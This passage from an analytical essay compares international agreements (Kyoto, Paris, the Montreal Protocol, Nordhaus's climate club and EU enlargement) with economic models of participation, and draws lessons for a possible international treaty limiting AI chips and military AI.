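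States could exaggerate how much an agreement would hurt them in order to get easier terms. This is a serious problem for an AI agreement, because governments can estimate how many advanced chips another country has, but it is much harder for them to judge how much a limit on military AI would weaken its armed forces. Negotiators could prevent such exaggeration by tying obligations to something they can measure, such as the amount of compute in a country. The obligations would then fit each state's circumstances less precisely, because two countries with the same number of chips may value them very differently.

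### Kyoto: targets for some

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 exempted developing countries from binding limits and set separate targets for industrialised ones. Compared with 1990, the European Union had to cut its emissions by 8 percent, while Iceland could increase them by 10 percent. By Thompson and Verdier's count, only 38 countries took on binding targets.

The negotiators kept adjusting the terms after 1997. Japan, Canada and Russia were holding out, so the European Union let them meet a larger share of their targets with the carbon that their forests and soils absorb. All three then ratified.

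The rule for entry into force had given them leverage. The protocol could take effect only if it was ratified by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Once the United States had refused to take part, the rest could not reach that share without Russia. The rule therefore had part of the effect of the unanimity requirement in Gilligan's model, because Russia could not stay out and still benefit from the cuts the protocol required of others. It also let Russia demand easier terms, whether or not it needed them.

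Kyoto supports part of Gilligan's argument. The European Union kept its own target while relaxing the terms for others, which would have been impossible under a single rule. But in Gilligan's model, the reluctant states make some cut in return, and Kyoto required none from developing countries. A member with no emissions limit has the same effect on the atmosphere as an outsider, so the number of parties to Kyoto greatly overstates how many states had agreed to change their behavior.

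One reason to include such states anyway, Thompson and Verdier suggest, is that other members can press them to do more later. But founders can sometimes deny benefits to outsiders, which gives those states a reason to make commitments, and that incentive is lost if founders admit everyone without requiring any.

The exemptions brought some states into Kyoto, but they also gave the United States, its most important potential member, a reason to stay out. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and China was exempt, so the two largest emitters had no binding target. The Senate also objected to economic harm, so we can't be sure that a more equal treaty would have passed.

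Easier terms also did not guarantee compliance. Canada had won its concession on forests, but in 2011, with its emissions well above its target, it announced that it was leaving the protocol. Withdrawal let it avoid the penalties for missing the target, and Gilligan's compliance condition does not account for this option.

### Paris: targets that states set for themselves

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each government to submit a pledge with a target of its own choosing and to update it every five years, but creates no legal duty to meet the target. This solved Kyoto's membership problem. Nearly every state joined, including China and, at first, the United States, and developing countries now make pledges too.

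The obligations became much weaker in return. Under Paris, as in Gilligan's model, targets differ from state to state, but no state's pledge depends on another's. In the model, a proposer can demand a deeper cut from state 2 because state 5 is also cutting, and if any state refuses its limit, there is no treaty. A government that makes a weak pledge under Paris still gets the full benefit of the others' pledges. The agreement is therefore a test of states choosing their own terms, not of states bargaining over different terms for each.

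The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) measures each year how far the pledges fall short. According to its October 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), about two-thirds of countries had made new pledges. If they carry them out in full, world emissions will fall by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035.

| Goal | Cut needed by 2035, from 2025 | Gap left in 2035 if countries meet their pledges |
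|---|---|---|
| Warming below 2°C | 24 percent | 6 billion tonnes |
| Return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible | 45 percent | 16 billion tonnes |

The gaps assume that countries also meet the pledges that depend on outside help. For comparison, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by 7.2 billion in 124 others.

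The gap shows that the pledges are too small, but not that Paris achieved nothing. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an article in the Vietnamese magazine Tạp chí Môi trường, reports that experts expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the agreement. The latest estimate is 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*. Some of that improvement would have come without the agreement, though nobody can say exactly how much, because solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasters had predicted.

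Compliance with the pledges is also a poor guide to their depth. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, points out that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that countries on course to meet theirs typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver.

Easy terms did not keep every member either. The United States could have replaced its pledge with a very weak one, but left the agreement in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in its projections.

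## Why states stay out of demanding agreements

A state that leaves the Paris Agreement still benefits from the emission cuts of every state that stays. Governments therefore have a reason to stay out of a demanding treaty even when they would all be better off if everyone joined. Gilligan's model leaves out this problem because his treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Economists who study environmental treaties usually assume that each state decides for itself whether to join, and most have reached more pessimistic conclusions.

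Much of the work on this question goes back to the economist Scott Barrett. No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or keep to it, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) looked for treaties that could hold together without outside enforcement. In both of his models, treaties did little good when many countries shared a resource.

### Three members out of ten

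Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reduced the argument to simple arithmetic. Suppose each of n identical states can act against a shared problem at a cost of c, and each state that acts gives every state, itself included, a benefit of b. No state will act alone if b is less than c, but all of them would be better off if all acted, provided nb is more than c.

Each state first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, based on what is best for the group, while outsiders decide separately and do nothing. Acting is worthwhile for a group of k members only if kb is at least c. The treaty is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

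With ten states, b = 2 and c = 5, two members would each give up 5 to receive 4, so they would do nothing. Three members would each receive 6, for a net gain of 1, while the seven outsiders would receive 6 and give up nothing. If one of the three left, the other two would stop acting and it would receive nothing, so it stays. If an outsider joined, it would receive 8 and give up 5, leaving it with 3 instead of 6, so it stays out. The number of members is therefore the smallest k for which kb is at least c.

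| States that act | Gain of each state that acts | Gain of each other state | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

The ten states together get less than a third of what they could have. With 190 states and the same costs and benefits, there would still be three members, and the other 187 would free ride. The model doesn't determine which three states join, but Barrett notes that if they choose one after another, the first seven will refuse, leaving the last three to join.

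More states join when cooperation is worth less. If acting cost 19 instead of 5, it would be worthwhile only if all ten states took part, so all ten would join, and each would gain 1. Barrett concluded that nearly every country will cooperate fully only when there is little to gain from it. The ten-member treaty also achieves less overall, with a total gain of 10 compared with 45 for the three-member treaty above.

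The model assumes that members always do what they promised. Even if states reliably keep their treaties, as the managerial school found, they may achieve very little because so few join demanding ones. Barrett thought that Downs and colleagues, the managerial school's critics, were probably right that most cooperation is shallow, but that free riding might explain this better than weak enforcement does.

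He also found that when states interact repeatedly and can punish one another, the largest group that can enforce its own treaty is again three. Suppose all ten states are acting, and one cheats for a period and then resumes acting. The other nine are supposed to punish it by not acting for a period. If they do, only the returning cheater acts, and each of the nine gets 2. If they forgive it, each gets 15. They would rather forgive, and because every state can foresee this, the threat doesn't deter cheating. In a group of three, each of the other two gets 2 by punishing and 1 by forgiving, so they will carry out the threat.

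Gilligan's condition for compliance covers whether the punishment would hurt the cheater enough, but not whether the other states would want to carry it out. Their threat to punish becomes less believable as the group grows. With two states the threat is always believable, so the problem could not appear in the two-state tariff model of Downs and colleagues.

### How asking for less can achieve more

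States in Barrett's example either act or don't, but a real treaty can require larger or smaller cuts. Economists usually assume that members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. Each member must then account for the damage its emissions do to all the others, so when a fourth state joins, the first three must cut further too. Every newcomer therefore makes the treaty stricter, unlike in bargaining over a single rule, where a reluctant newcomer weakens it. The rising cost of the cuts drives members out.

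In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the field, Harstad (2024) reports that at most three countries join an agreement in models with the cost and damage functions economists most often use. Karp (2018) points out that relaxing the assumptions about those functions might reverse this pessimistic conclusion, although it still dominates the profession. The conclusion also fits some treaties badly. Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, observe that the standard model cannot explain why nearly every state joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

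Their explanation is that members may deliberately ask less of themselves than would be best for the group. An earlier paper, *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004), models this by having members count only a fraction, α, of the damage their emissions do to the group. When α is 1, they cut emissions as much as is best for the group. A lower α means a more modest treaty.

In one of Finus's examples, the cost of a cut rises with its square. Take as the unit the cut that each state would make without any treaty. In a treaty with n members, each member then cuts αn units, and no member gains by leaving as long as

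α(2n − 1) − 1 ≥ (α²n² − 1)/2.

The left side is what a member would lose by leaving, because both it and the remaining members would cut less. The right side is the cost it would save. When α falls, the main term on the left shrinks in proportion to α, but the main term on the right shrinks in proportion to α². Making the agreement less demanding therefore reduces the savings from leaving faster than it reduces the losses.

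Three states join an agreement at full ambition. Finus finds that five join when ambition is lowered to α = 0.65. Applying his formula to ten states shows how much participation can grow as ambition falls.

| Treaty | Members | Each member cuts | All ten states cut | Each member's gain over no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 | – |
| α = 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| α = 0.65 | 5 | 3.25 | 21.25 | 6.5 |
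| α = 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 19.4 |
| Best for all ten, but unstable | 10 | 10 | 100 | 40.5 |

The modest ten-member treaty achieves only about a third of the ideal cut, but nearly half of the ideal gain, because the first cuts are the cheapest. It also makes each member cut slightly more than the ambitious three-member treaty does. So if depth means how much a treaty changes its members' behaviour, the broad treaty here is also the deeper one. It is shallow only compared with what its ten members could achieve together. Finus proves for his two examples, but not for every case, that each member cuts more as a more modest treaty attracts others.

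In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett similarly found that countries would often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one. The broad treaty is the one that would be best for all countries if all of them had to join, and Barrett somewhat weakened his usual standard of rationality to derive it. The same reasoning offers some defence of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own pledges. In Harstad's (2022) model, such pledges lead to smaller cuts and lower gains for a given group of members, but the result reverses when he takes participation into account.

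However, a modest agreement achieves more than a demanding one only if three conditions hold. First, the early steps must cost much less than the later ones. If the states in the arithmetic example could do half as much at half the cost, so that c is 2.5 and b is 1, three states would still join, and the total gain would fall from 45 to 22.5. Second, every partial step must reduce the harm, which a lax cap on AI training might not do. Third, the extra members must matter. If three states do nearly all the damage, weakening their duties to attract another hundred would achieve little.

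The members also have to keep to their modest terms. In the ten-member treaty above, they could double their gains by moving to the ideal cut, but states would then start to leave. Spycher and Winkler (2020), in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, doubt that members will hold back once they have joined. In their model, governments choose the officials who will set emissions. A government that already knows it is a member appoints someone who cares more about the environment than it does, which completely offsets the modest terms and leads back to the small, deep treaty. If governments instead appoint the officials first and let them decide whether to join, a treaty modest enough to attract every state ends up both broad and deep. This second result, however, assumes that every government knows exactly what every official wants.

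A modest treaty is safest when it replaces a stricter one. Finus shows that if a small, ambitious treaty already exists, outsiders will join a milder version only if total emissions fall, in which case everyone gains. If no treaty exists, states may settle for a modest one that does less good than an ambitious one would have, although he thinks this unlikely.

### Rewards for members and conditions for starting

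Another remedy is to reward states for joining or penalize them for staying out. In the ten-state example, joining costs a state 5 and gives it back 2, so it loses 3 whatever the others do. A members-only benefit worth at least 3 to each state would cover that loss, and all ten could join without any of them being worse off. A penalty of 3 on outsiders would work equally well.

The exclusive benefit must be larger if outsiders gain something extra from the members' restraint. If staying out of a cap on AI training gave a state a commercial or military lead worth 4, the exclusive benefit would have to be worth at least 7. The value of the benefit may also grow with the number of members. Access to the members' markets, for example, is worth little when there are only two members, so a treaty may need a sizeable group of founders before the benefit attracts anyone else.

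Finus doubts that governments will use such rewards widely. Most reported cases of states tying an environmental treaty to some other benefit involve only two countries. He thinks that large package deals are difficult to negotiate, and that it would be hard to shut a country out of a trade agreement or a defence pact for refusing to sign an environmental treaty.

Negotiators much more often use a minimum participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until a given number of states have ratified it. If the ten states set the number at ten and every state believed the clause would hold, all would join, since refusing would leave each of them with nothing instead of 15. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could still gain 13 each by going ahead. They would then have good reason to rewrite the clause, and the tenth state knows this. Gilligan's assumption that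 one refusal stops the whole treaty is doubtful for the same reason.

In this example, only a clause requiring three members is fully believable, and it would attract three. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require. He suspects that the clauses mostly help states coordinate, by assuring each one that it will not have to act before enough others do. Finus, who is more hopeful, cites theoretical work in which such clauses make treaties more successful, and says that almost all environmental treaties have them. A clause can be based on emissions as well as the number of states, as Kyoto's was, but this gives large polluters such as Russia more leverage.

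Members can also use the length of the treaty to put pressure on outsiders. In Harstad's account, countries invest less in clean technology when they expect to renegotiate soon, because a country that has already invested will get a smaller emission allowance next time. A small group may still prefer a short treaty, hoping that more states will join the next one. A state considering staying out can foresee that its absence may lead to a short treaty and less investment, so free riding becomes less attractive and the group can be larger.

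### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed to solve the problem with a club of countries that uses tariffs. Each member would adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus (2015) tested the idea in *Climate Clubs* with a model of 15 countries and regions, using economic data for 2011. He tried four carbon prices and eleven tariffs, from 0 to 10 percent, and for each combination searched for a set of members that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

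Without a tariff, no region in the model joined at any carbon price. When the model started with the industrialised countries that had Kyoto Protocol targets, and no penalties, the group dissolved in every simulation.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What tariffs achieved |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9 percent | Every region joined at about 2 percent or more |
| $25 | 18 percent | Every region joined at about 2 percent or more |
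| $50 | 36 percent | Over 90 percent of the possible gains at 5 percent or more |
| $100 | 72 percent | Some regions stayed out even at 10 percent |

In Nordhaus's model, if the other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25, the United States is better off outside by $8.2 billion a year without a tariff. With a 4 percent tariff, it is better off inside by $44.1 billion. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge countries still outside, and this income disappears if everyone joins. If all the other regions belonged, a 2 percent tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it left, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving. That saving is the same whoever else belongs, because the model treats every tonne of emissions as equally harmful.

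The trade-off between breadth and depth therefore also applies within the club. A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive but does not raise the cost of staying out. At $100, most regions prefer to pay a medium tariff, and the penalty is weak because few members are left to charge it. The average world carbon price is then lower than it would be with a $50 target. The regions that would have to change most are also the most likely to refuse. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent and the European Union in 83 percent, but India joined in 53 percent and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45 percent.

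Nordhaus wanted one carbon price for all but the poorest countries, without payments between members, because he thought terms that vary by country lead to endless bargaining. Suppose three countries can divide a gain of 300 and any two of them can decide the split. An equal split gives each 100, but two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer. He thought Kyoto's separate targets had this weakness. It is also a drawback of the differentiated obligations that Gilligan's model favours, though the model avoids it by having a proposer make a single offer that the others can only accept or refuse.

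The results also depend on outsiders accepting the tariffs without retaliating. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the World Trade Organization works by consensus, so the states that the tariffs would hurt could block the change. He warned of a serious danger to open trade and presented the simulations as an extended example rather than a specific plan. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett had already argued that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack both credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate but linked treaties on individual gases.

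### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest evidence that penalties and rewards can make a treaty both broader and deeper comes from the agreements to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy this layer. Governments first agreed on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which did not require them to cut anything. They followed it with the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

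Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting Approaches*, recalls that only 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included the United States and the main producers in Western Europe, so this small group held a large share of the market. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989, when its members accounted for about four-fifths of world consumption. By contrast, nearly two years after governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, only 16 countries had ratified it, and Benedick notes that most of them were small island states.

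The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised members to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members also had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members were exempt from the ban if they could show that they met the protocol's limits. Each new member closed another market to the remaining non-members, which made staying out more costly.

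The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that consumed little of the ozone-depleting chemicals postpone their cuts for ten years. That was not enough for China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay extra for them. At a meeting in London in 1990, members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Benedick counted 168 ratifications by 1999, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

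The obligations grew over the same years. In London, members agreed to end industrialised countries' use of the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They later added other chemicals, including, in 2016, a group of CFC substitutes that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. An amendment that adds new chemicals binds only the states that ratify it. But if members fail to reach consensus on speeding up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, a qualified majority can make the decision, which then binds all members. Reluctant members therefore had no veto over this kind of deepening, unlike the states that oppose production limits in the plastics talks.

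Barrett considered the result close to full cooperation, and credited the threat of trade sanctions, which Kyoto lacked, with deterring free riders. But this case calls for caution, mainly because the benefits of banning CFCs were so large compared with the costs that, in his judgement, every industrialised country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. In the ten-state example, this is like reducing the cost of acting from 5 to 1.5. Each state gets back 2 from its own action, so it would act without a treaty and there would be no free-riding problem.

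American estimates from the time support him. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to the United States at about $21 billion. It valued the benefits, mostly skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades, at about $3.6 trillion with the protocol and $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and chemical companies could expect to profit from the substitutes.

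However, Sunstein (2007) stresses in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that no nation could make significant progress alone on either ozone depletion or climate change, especially in the long run. If only the rich countries had banned CFCs, production could have moved elsewhere and grown with demand in China and India. By Barrett's account, the protocol was needed to solve this part of the problem. Its trade restrictions and fund were meant to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and stop producers from relocating to states outside the treaty.

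The substitutes were also less certain in 1987 than they seem in hindsight. Companies had little reason to invest in them until governments committed to cuts, so the treaty helped make later cuts cheap. New evidence helped too, as scientists firmly linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole in 1988. It is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions and the fund each contributed, because China and India joined when members were offering money and threatening their trade at the same time.

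The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that a treaty can grow deeper as it grows broader. It also suggests that penalties and money can bring in reluctant states once the largest players want to act anyway, but it is weak evidence that these incentives could push the largest players into cuts they do not want. The penalties were also unusually easy to target, because the harmful substance was itself a product that a few companies made and many countries imported. Advanced AI chips are similar, at least until outsiders can make their own, but a trained AI model is not, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more.

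## Starting with a few willing states and adding others later

The Montreal Protocol became stricter as its membership grew from a small group to nearly every state. Many other multilateral organisations started much smaller than their founders wanted them to become. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that founders can have good reasons to start small. They compared inclusive agreements, which cover nearly all of their intended members from the start, with sequential ones, in which the states that want the most cooperation go first and later admit others whose preferences have moved closer to their own. They expected sequential agreements to end up deeper, even once they had grown large.

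### Nine states and one sea

A small example shows why the order in which states join could matter. Nine states share a sea, and each wants a different limit on discharges to apply to everyone. The strictest wants 10 units, the next 20, and so on up to 90. A state not bound by a limit discharges 100. Once a limit exists, members can change it only by a two-thirds majority.

If all nine found the agreement together and adopt the middle state's choice, the limit is 50 and any change needs six votes. Suppose the four most reluctant states then see new evidence of damage and lower their preferred limits by 20 units each, to 40, 50, 60 and 70. Five of the nine now want a limit below 50, which is one vote short. The keenest states can't tighten the limit until a sixth state changes its mind, so the pace of tightening depends on states that preferred a weak limit from the start.

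Now suppose the five most willing states start alone and adopt their middle member's choice, which is 30. They then admit the other states, whose preferences have not changed, one at a time.

| Members | Limit | Members discharge | Outsiders discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 30 | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Six | 30 | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| Seven | 30 | 210 | 200 | 410 |
| Eight | 30 | 240 | 100 | 340 |
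| Nine, added one at a time | 40 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Nine, all founders | 50 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

With eight members, five want a laxer limit, but they need six votes. The ninth member also wants one and gives them the sixth vote, so the limit rises to 40, the strictest level that any of the six prefers.

The first three newcomers reduce total discharge without weakening the limit. The ninth state increases the total, because the eight existing members each discharge 10 units more while the newcomer discharges only 60 less. The founders would do better to make the ninth state wait. If it comes to prefer a limit below about 38 while the others' preferences stay the same, its entry reduces the total. If it comes to prefer 30 or less, the limit doesn't change.

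Downs and colleagues concluded that founders should admit a state only when its entry brings an immediate gain. A reluctant state admitted early, in the hope that it will change its mind, would have a vote in the meantime, and members can seldom expel one another. If its preferences are moving toward those of the founders, it will dilute the agreement less the later it joins.

The second stage of the argument assumes that preferences have stopped changing. The states still outside may always want less, but the two-thirds rule lets founders admit some of them anyway. In the example, a group of five can add three such states without changing the limit, and the ninth member moves it by only one step. Each further step takes three more members. A group that grew from 5 to 31 in this way would end up with the limit that state 11 prefers. If all 31 had founded the agreement and started from the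 middle state's choice, they would have kept the limit that state 16 prefers.

The limit may move by more than one step, though, which weakens the protection. When the ninth state joins, the state that prefers 40 has the deciding vote, and it would slightly prefer a limit of 49 to the existing 30. A reluctant member that controls which proposals come to a vote could therefore get a limit of 49, almost as lax as the one the nine would have chosen together.

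The example also assumes that outsiders want to join. A state that prefers a limit of 90 would rather free ride than accept a limit of 30, so it will apply only if the members offer an exclusive benefit.

### What the founders need

The argument depends on three conditions. The founders must want more cooperation than the other states, since otherwise they gain nothing by starting alone. The latecomers' preferences must move towards the founders' in a way the founders can predict. And the founders must control admission.

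Downs and colleagues thought this approach least suited to security agreements. Its conditions would be hard to meet there. Founders would admit their rivals last, but those are the states whose weapons worry them most, and a rival outside the agreement can keep arming. It may also see the founding group as an alliance against it, which would make it less willing to cooperate. An AI agreement that limited military uses or let inspectors into data centres would have the same problems.

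Even when outsiders move closer to the founders' position, the founders may change theirs. Suppose that, in the eight-member group above, the state that preferred 30 elects a government that prefers 40. Six members would then want a laxer limit and have the votes to get it, which would do as much harm as admitting the ninth state too early.

There is some evidence that such changes matter in practice. Schneider (2014), in *Domestic Politics and the Widening-Deepening Trade-Off in the European Union*, points out that coalitions in European countries change often, and that governments can diverge even when no new state joins. In negotiations over the European Union (EU) budget from 1977 to 2006, she found that governments were less willing to contribute when the parties in power across Europe differed more, but that enlargement did not cause those differences.

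Control over admission is also less useful if members misjudge the applicants. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin (2017), in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, built a computer simulation in which members vote for applicants they expect to move the organisation towards their own positions. The further an applicant's position is from a member's, the more likely that member is to misjudge it. Once admitted, a misjudged applicant votes for others it believes are close to its own position, so one or two mistakes can shift the whole organisation. When the founders have similar positions, they make fewer mistakes, and the organisation expands more slowly and drifts less.

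The simulation shows that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Gray and colleagues illustrate it with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991 to make their economies more competitive. Brazil and Argentina later had economic crises and wanted Venezuela's cheap oil. According to a former Brazilian foreign minister, they wrongly thought they could influence Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. Some reports now describe the bloc as the kind of regional integration that Chávez wanted.

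A state applying to join has a strong incentive to look more cooperative than it is. The founding states can ask it to change its laws first, which is harder to fake than a promise, but even then they learn little about what its next government will do.

### Twenty environmental agreements

Downs and colleagues tested their argument by comparing twenty environmental agreements. They classified an agreement as inclusive if its founders had tried to bring in nearly all the intended members at the start, and as sequential if they had not. They also rated each agreement's depth on a five-point scale.

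| | Inclusive | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 13 | 7 |
| Average depth | 1.62 | 3.43 |
| Average number of states | 82 | 94 |

The sequential agreements were about twice as deep and, on average, slightly larger, so their greater depth doesn't come from having stayed small. This suggests that a large membership doesn't always make an agreement shallow.

However, the comparison has only seven sequential agreements, so a few doubtful ratings could change their average noticeably. Changing one rating by two points would move the average by 0.29. The classification is also open to question, because founders don't always say which states they eventually hope to include, and the researchers had to judge what they intended. Knowing that an agreement turned out well makes it easier to see a plan behind its growth. Still, a couple of misclassifications would not erase the gap. If two sequential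 agreements rated 4 really belonged with the inclusive ones, the averages would be 3.2 for the sequential agreements and 1.93 for the inclusive ones.

The more serious difficulty is working out what caused the difference. The ratings don't separate what a treaty achieved from changes that would have happened anyway, such as a cheaper technology replacing a dirty one. Founders may also choose to start small when a few keen states can do a lot by themselves, and invite everyone when the problem needs everyone. In that case the nature of the problem would explain the depth, and a government that used the sequential method on a harder problem would not get the same depth.

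The comparison may also leave out failures. An agreement that started small and never attracted new members looks like a minor regional treaty rather than a failed attempt at sequential construction. The seven sequential agreements in the sample averaged 94 members, so they had mostly succeeded in growing. A government deciding how to start an agreement would also want to know how many others started small and never grew.

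### What happened as the European Union grew

The other test in the 1998 article covered trade within the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, from 1958 to 1992. The Community grew from six members to twelve, and trade among its members kept growing as new ones joined. This supports the argument only weakly, because world trade was growing fast too. Rising incomes and falling transport costs would have increased trade within Europe even if the Community had never admitted new members.

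Later researchers had better tools. In *Assessing the Enlargement and Deepening of the European Union*, Gil-Pareja, Llorca and Martínez-Serrano (2008) used a gravity model, the same kind of model that Bearce and colleagues later applied to the world trade system. They found that both the original members and the successive enlargements increased trade within the bloc, and that deeper integration increased it further. In an earlier version of the study (Gil, Llorca and Martínez Serrano, 2007), they concluded that the growth in trade within the bloc did not depend on when a country had joined. This is what one would expect if newcomers had come to want as much openness as the founders by the time they joined.

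The EU's largest enlargement was in 2004, when ten countries joined, most of them formerly communist. The International Monetary Fund's *Economic Benefits from Deep Integration* (2025) estimates that this substantially raised incomes in the existing members as well as the new ones. The gains were larger in regions that had better access to finance and closer ties to international supply chains before they joined. That fits the advice to admit states when they are ready, but we can't tell from higher incomes whether the members could still agree on strict rules.

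Many people feared that the EU could not keep passing laws easily after its eastern enlargement. Under the EU's usual procedure, a majority of governments that represents most of the population can pass a law against the wishes of the rest. Even so, 65 percent of EU citizens in a 2009 survey thought that the new members had made the Union harder to manage. Toshkov (2017), in *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity*, found little sign of a breakdown. Directives are laws that set goals for every member state. Member governments, acting alone or with the European Parliament, adopted 276 directives in the five years before the enlargement and 220 in the five years after. But the EU's executive, the European Commission, adopted more directives of its own over the same years. The number of regulations, another type of law, had fallen by about a third well before the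 new members joined and then stayed level.

Directives proposed after the enlargement also passed faster. Governments and the Parliament adopted more than 60 percent of them within two years, compared with a little under half of the earlier ones. Toshkov thinks a growing habit of striking early deals explains at least part of this.

His most useful evidence for the sequencing argument concerns whether newcomers could hold the others back. He used experts' estimates of what each government wanted on 115 disputed points in proposed laws. The twelve states that joined in 2004 and 2007 held similar positions on 79 of them. On 28 of those 79, they also wanted to keep policy roughly as it was, but in 15 of the 28 cases the final law moved away from existing policy anyway. The newcomers were too few, and too small, to block most laws.

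An earlier study, *Too big to run* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2011), found instead that a larger membership slowed law-making. It analysed every directive, regulation and decision that the Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. Its data include the enlargements of the 1980s and 1990s but only about two years after 2004, while Toshkov's run to 2012. Hertz and Leuffen used a statistical model that allows for changing circumstances, whereas Toshkov simply compared laws proposed before and after May 2004. Both findings could be right, since more members may slow each decision somewhat while better procedures make up for the delay.

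Nugent (2015) supports this explanation. In *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, he argues that every enlargement led to treaty changes and other reforms that made decisions more efficient, except the first, which brought in the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland in 1973. In Toshkov's voting records from 2007 to 2015, the United Kingdom is the clear outlier, with 58 votes against or abstentions. Denmark had 42, but the Netherlands, a founder, had 46, so late entry alone doesn't make a state reluctant.

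The newcomer's preferences matter more. Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014), in *Wider and deeper*, argue that the effect of enlargement depends on how those preferences compare with the existing members'. Admitting a reluctant state may cause gridlock for a time, which can then push members to adopt procedures that allow deeper integration. If this is right, the rule about immediate gains is too strict, because founders might accept a loss now to get the reforms that follow. But this would be a gamble, because the reforms may need the reluctant newcomers' consent.

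When an agreement adds members in stages, existing members can also deepen it before each new group joins. Kelemen, Menon and Slapin's introduction to *The European Union* (2014) describes Maurits van der Veen's study of two such cases, the Hague summit of 1969 and the treaty negotiations of 1991. In both, members agreed on further integration while they still had the votes, because they expected enlargement to make it harder.

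In the same collection, Frank Schimmelfennig found that enlargement was an important cause of opt-outs and special arrangements, which exempt or exclude some members from common policies. The best-known example is the euro, which 21 of the EU's 27 members now use, according to IP Quarterly's *Brussels Briefing*. The EU's total membership therefore overstates how many states accept its deepest obligations, and part of its success comes from letting obligations differ among members rather than from the order in which they joined.

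The record is also worse where one government can still block a decision. The Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank, reports that vetoes and threats of vetoes have become more common on subjects that require unanimity, which include foreign policy, taxation and enlargement itself. Hungary joined in 2004, and under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 until 2026, it persistently refused to support joint decisions to help Ukraine. The other members found ways round him, as in December 2023, when he left the room while they agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. But Hungary shows that a state's preferences can move away from the founders' after it has joined, when it is too late to delay its entry.

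### Why the world trade system had a different experience

GATT also started small and grew, yet Bearce and colleagues found that its effect on trade declined as members joined. This does not directly contradict the sequencing argument. Downs and colleagues claimed only that an agreement that starts small ends up deeper than if everyone had joined at the start, which could be true even if it weakens as it grows. To test that claim on GATT, we would have to know how GATT would have done with a hundred founders.

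GATT also failed to meet the conditions. Its founders included India and Brazil, which were firmly protectionist, so not all of them wanted more open trade than the states outside did. Later members did not have to open their markets first. Yugoslavia, for example, joined in 1966 with a socialist economy. *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf, 2017) studied when countries applied between 1948 and 2014 and how long their negotiations took. Democracies, and countries whose foreign policies resembled those of existing members, applied earlier and got in faster. Openness to trade had no clear effect. By Davis and Wilf's count, 64 former colonies got in almost automatically.

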